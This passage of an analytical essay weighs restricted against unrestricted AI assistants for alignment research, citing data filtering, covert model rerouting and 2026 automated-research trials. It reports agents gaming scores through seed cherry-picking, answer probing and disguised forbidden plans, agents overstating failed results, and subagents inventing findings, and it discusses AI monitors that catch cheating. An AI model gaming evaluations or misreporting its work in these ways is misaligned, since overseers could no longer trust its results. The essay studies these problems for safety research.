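Outside the gap, the model performed well. It was competitive with the leading specialised models at predicting how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins. In the developers' tests, it beat the other models at telling harmful mutations from harmless ones in the parts of human DNA that do not code for proteins. It could also design working viruses, but only ones that infect bacteria.

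A restriction can be fairly precise, even when it has to separate two kinds of virus. But there is no version of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses included, so nobody can say how much leaving them out reduced its performance on other tasks. The restriction also removed exactly the part that a researcher working on a vaccine against a human virus would need.

Anthropic got a less complete result when it filtered the training data of a medium-sized language model. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. As with Evo 2, most of the model's other work did not need the filtered subject.

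### Removing alignment from the training data

For an alignment assistant, the risky subject may be alignment itself, because reading about oversight techniques can help a model predict what its overseers will try. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving out documents about how models work internally and how to detect misaligned ones. The crude version would drop LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the machine learning papers on arXiv. The post argues that this could make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability.

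Filtering alignment research out of the training data might do little harm to a model that writes marketing copy, but an assistant that is supposed to do alignment research would lose its knowledge of the field. Developers could give the assistant relevant papers when it needs them. However, it would then know what the filter was meant to hide, and reading a few papers is a poor substitute for having learned the subject.

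*Alignment Pretraining* gives a second reason to want such a filter. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, which suggests that such text may be partly self-fulfilling. But one of the researchers said in a discussion of the paper that they did not expect to recommend filtering. It would probably make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which could harm both automated alignment research and the advice that models give to policymakers.

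In one study, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data worked better than filtering out text about misaligned AI. The added documents cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, and some of the benefit survived later training. The models were small, but the result gives developers an option that leaves the assistant's knowledge intact. Filtering would also miss discussions of misaligned AI in some novels and allegories.

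Nobody appears to have measured how much worse a filtered model is at alignment research. One reader of the truth-seeking post suspected that strict limits on knowledge would be "plausibly crippling" for many kinds of research help. The loss should depend on the task. A model without knowledge of alignment might still write good code for an experiment, but it would struggle to identify which experiments were worth running.

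### Sending some requests to a weaker model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and restrict what users can get from it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, automated classifiers screened each request and sent those about hacking or biology to a weaker model, with a notice to the user. Users got no notice when the restriction applied to work on building advanced AI models, such as the infrastructure for training them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered these requests but gave deliberately worse answers.

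Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. AI researchers were furious, including some safety researchers who usually side with the company. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

A hidden restriction is especially bad for net research value because users who don't know that a weaker model wrote the answer will trust it based on the strong model's record and check it too little. If they knew, they could check it more carefully or do the work another way. In an experiment, the result could be worse than a refusal, since a badly built training run may produce a wrong finding that looks real.

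The small share of traffic is not very reassuring either. If those requests were the most valuable 0.03 percent, they would account for 1.7 percent of all value under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, and 26 percent with an exponent of 1.2. These figures are upper limits, because most of the requests were surely less valuable than that and a weaker answer is usually still worth something.

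Independent tests from soon after the release show how an average can hide this sort of loss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice. It first let the weaker Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and then counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent.

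Much of the value remains when a good substitute model takes over a restricted task. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of those it handled itself. On tasks where the classifiers had switched to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. The two sets of tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the switch lowered performance, but it is much smaller than the gap between an answer and a refusal.

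At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. In Anthropic's own tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research", because it still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, which are dangerous subjects but also a large part of medicine.

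There is much less evidence about alignment researchers. By autumn 2026, the limits on AI development covered a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. One safety researcher, who trains models from scratch to study how their data affects them, reported no trouble using Fable to run and monitor the training. Ambitious attempts to speed up the training did trigger the classifiers, particularly the analysis of detailed records of what the processors were doing. The researcher could not yet tell how much this mattered, but called it the first case where the limits might materially affect their safety work.

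That is one person's experience, and a mild one. But it fits the worry about shared bottlenecks, because a classifier can't easily distinguish a request to speed up a training run meant to make AI safer from one meant just to make it more capable. Anthropic's answer for biology is to give verified professionals fuller access, and it is considering something similar for cyber defence, but the plans it has described do not mention alignment researchers.

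## Trials of automated alignment and AI research

In four trials in 2026, general AI agents worked on research problems for days, and people then examined the results. None of the trials included a restricted assistant, but they show how much of the unrestricted agents' output held up when checked and which abilities the work needed.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April, Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong AI model with guidance only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company chose this problem partly because a computer can score it.

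In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. A weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and a student with 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The score was the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The student's best possible accuracy is what it reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent and the student's best possible accuracy is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has recovered three quarters of the gap.

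Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents spent another five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe several:

- On a set of mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer.
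- On a set of programming questions, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- Agents trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept whichever version happened to score best.
- Agents worked out hidden answers by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed. If the score went up, the changed answer was correct.

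The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Further tests reduced the apparent value of the honest methods too. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics but only 47 percent on programming, still twice as much as the human-tuned methods. The next best recovered 75 percent on mathematics and made the student worse at programming. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

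Anthropic's summary calls the method that failed on a large model the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap on the chat task. They suspect that their own simple way of applying it caused the failure. One failed attempt does not prove that the agents' ideas cannot work on large models. Still, the agents' lead over the researchers fell from about four to one on the task the agents had practised on to two to one on programming, and nobody has yet measured a benefit in production.

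Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with them would have, but they don't give hours. They also put a lot of work into the test before the agents started, for example by removing patterns in the data that would give away the answers. This work counts as checking too, because a careless test would have accepted many more of the tricks. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to replace proposing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

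### Ten alignment failures

In August, Anthropic published a broader study in which agents tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and got a score, then tried again.

The score is the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes, combined over three to five benchmarks. The researchers used the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that perfects two benchmarks but leaves a third where it was therefore scores zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic reports these results for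 the best methods:

| Failure | Gap closed | Size of the larger model used to test transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
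| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 26% | 2 times |

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They averaged 2.5 years in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, cost around $130 per failure in model use, excluding the graphics processors. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

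Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the people. The people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents saw the score of every attempt and could improve on it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. With such strict scoring, an untested idea can easily fail because of a detail that one trial run would have revealed.

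The agents' result is also the highest of roughly 150 scores, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would on average score about 8 points above its true value.

The most striking figures also compare averages, although a safety team would use the best proposal. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human one.

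The transfer tests are better evidence than the contest with people. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their results on that benchmark kept working on larger models. They also did better than no training on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

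Anthropic also ran a test closer to its own needs, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the Sonnet agents tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. However, the agents were working directly towards the Petri score on ten failures, while a company has to train its model for much else. None of the study's tests showed whether the improvements would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

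AI did most of the checking, because people could not have inspected 1,601 methods by rerunning them. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code for banned shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. After the runs, AI reviewers searched the full records and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Other agents had imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan.

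None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, the reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same things they would. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to mention it in their written reasoning, which later models may not do.

### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI set a harder task in October. Models had to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Each model's score was the share of SDPO's improvement that its own technique achieved.

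*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, on a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from repeating nearly identical runs until one did well by chance. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded the lucky reruns, the figure fell to 15 percent, and this remaining gain apparently came from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

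Both models had presented their work as a success, although their own records show they had identified that the reruns would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. The write-ups described each new mechanism at length, even though the mechanisms had little effect. They hardly acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Little of this was outright false, so a reader looking only for false statements would have missed the problem. To check each result, Epoch's staff had to work out where the improvement came from.

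Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO but never mentioned the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. So part of the difficulty was making a known idea work, rather than coming up with a new one.

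### Two unpublished questions

The fourth trial had no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The people who wrote those papers then graded what the agents wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

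One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, processors for experiments and open web access.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They set up and repaired rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in once to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, once to give the agents a sixth day when their drafts fell short, and once to ask for a more readable version. The researchers then rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

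The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. In the study of tabular data, the agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the remaining days. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show that no method would work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

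These weaknesses were not hard to find, since the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections in round after round. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught it each time. This fits Greenblatt's impression that much low-quality work is easy to expose if somebody asks about it. But the writing made the work harder to review, and Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important."

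Reviews like these take days of work by experts who already know the question well. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that their team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' records to learn what had gone wrong. An ordinary user would not need to read those records, but would still have to read a dense paper to find out that it was useless.

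Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, so the original software alone probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have come out since.

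### Could a restricted assistant have done as well?

Once checking was accounted for, unrestricted agents kept much of their advantage on some types of task and almost none on others.

The agents did best on automatically scored tasks, and a narrow agent could plausibly have matched many of those results. The August agents mostly applied known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published approach, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. An agent that could only write training data, start a training run and read the score might have found similar methods. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Sonnet 5 was allowed to create only training data.

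Anthropic also repeated the sycophancy work with parts of the setup removed. The agents did not do detectably worse without internet access. Without the survey of earlier research, they closed about 21 percent of the gap instead of 29. This is the closest any of the trials came to testing a restriction. It suggests that limiting an agent's access has little effect on such a task, and less than limiting its background information about the field. But each condition had only one run, so chance could explain the difference.

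An assistant that could not act at all would have needed more help. If a person had spent 15 minutes starting each of the 1,601 August methods and reporting the score back, the work would have taken about 400 hours and cost $60,000 at the researchers' rate of pay. A simple program could do this instead, but the program and the assistant would together form an agent. That agent might also perform poorly, because Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed series of steps. When agents could choose their own steps, they ran cheap experiments first and investigated why a run had failed before giving up on an idea.

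Removing dangerous skills could also hinder this research. An assistant with no knowledge of jailbreaks or deception might struggle to write training data against them, though nobody has tested this. Changing the test setup can reduce gaming without restricting the agents' abilities. By August, the agents handed over a trained model and never saw the test questions or answers, which prevented several of the tricks used in April.

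In **engineering within a human design**, a person decides what to build or test and the agent carries it out. The agents in the Kirgis trial were good at running experiments, but Epoch's agents could not fully reproduce SDPO even with the paper. A narrow programming agent in a sealed environment could probably have done most of the work that succeeded. It would still have needed enough general knowledge of computers to fix problems such as the repeated crashes of four rented machines in the tabular study.

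The sealed environment might also reduce how much researchers need to trust the agents. In one of the Kirgis runs, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files. This would have mattered little if the token had given no access to anything outside the sealed environment. A non-agentic assistant could have written much of the code, but the agents saved researchers the work of running it and reporting every error message.

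A restricted assistant could most easily have matched the agents' net result in **open-ended research**, because the agents did so poorly there. The graders liked the agents' literature surveys and opening hypotheses, but an assistant that only answers questions could have supplied both in an afternoon, and the researchers could have designed better tests themselves. They would have lost some minor findings. In the persona study, for example, training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the authors found potentially interesting.

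This is weak support for restriction, because it shows only that the unrestricted agents of mid-2026 added little on two hard questions, and a better agent could change that quickly. If most of the value of research comes from a few exceptional results, even a modest improvement on open-ended work could be worth more than everything a restricted assistant saves on checking.

Restricted assistants might be more useful alongside the agents than in place of them. Anthropic suggests training a model to forecast whether an alignment method will work before anyone tries it, so that slow and expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. The forecasting model of Mule and colleagues makes similar predictions for other AI research. Such a model could be useful without matching the agents' output.

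Fable 5, one of the two models Epoch tested, may already have been partly restricted. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their trial because Anthropic had limited the AI development work it could do. Those limits could explain some of Fable 5's poor result if they affected Epoch's task, but finding out would require running the same model without them.

### A direct test

A direct test would randomly assign researchers to different assistants and give them the same tasks. METR used this design in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. To test restriction, one group would use a restricted assistant and another would use the best general agent. A third group would use a general model about as capable as the restricted one, to separate the effect of restriction from the effect of lower capability. A fourth group would work without AI.

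The trial should include scored tasks, engineering tasks and open-ended questions. Anthropic's benchmarks could supply the scored tasks. For the engineering tasks, the researchers could copy *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of research agents in which an earlier paper's author supplies the research direction, so a poor result is more likely to come from bad execution than from a bad idea. Shadow evaluations could supply the open-ended questions.

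Everyone involved would record the time they spent on setting up, prompting, checking, repairing, monitoring and handling incidents. Independent experts would then grade the finished work without knowing which assistant had helped. They would have to rerun a sample of the experiments, because a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. If the argument for restriction is right, the restricted assistant should provide a larger fraction of the unrestricted assistant's value after these costs are subtracted than before.

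Escaped errors would be the hardest part to measure, because they are rare when people check properly. A trial would need about 1,300 outputs from each assistant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in the worked example (1 percent against 0.17 percent).

Planting known errors would make the test much smaller. At the detection speeds in the example, an error in the unrestricted output has a 61 percent chance of surviving half an hour of review, compared with 5 percent for one in the restricted output. About 15 planted errors per assistant would probably be enough to detect a difference that large. The planted errors would have to resemble the assistants' real mistakes, including misleading write-ups like those Epoch found. The researchers could also mislabel some outputs to find out whether people check less when they believe an assistant is restricted.

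Even a careful trial could miss the rare results that matter most. If one in a hundred of an assistant's outputs is exceptional, a trial with 60 outputs per assistant has a 55 percent chance of including no exceptional ones from that assistant. A restricted assistant that could never produce such a result might then look as good as one that occasionally does. Graders could partly make up for this by judging how promising the unfinished ideas are, but people often get such fuzzy judgments wrong.

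The scored part would be cheap enough to do first. Anthropic has published the code for its August study, and running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in model use. Repeating all ten failures with a restricted agent would therefore cost roughly $10,000, plus processor time and checkers' wages. The open-ended part would cost far more per result, because each question needs researchers who have not yet published their answer and can spend days grading someone else's.
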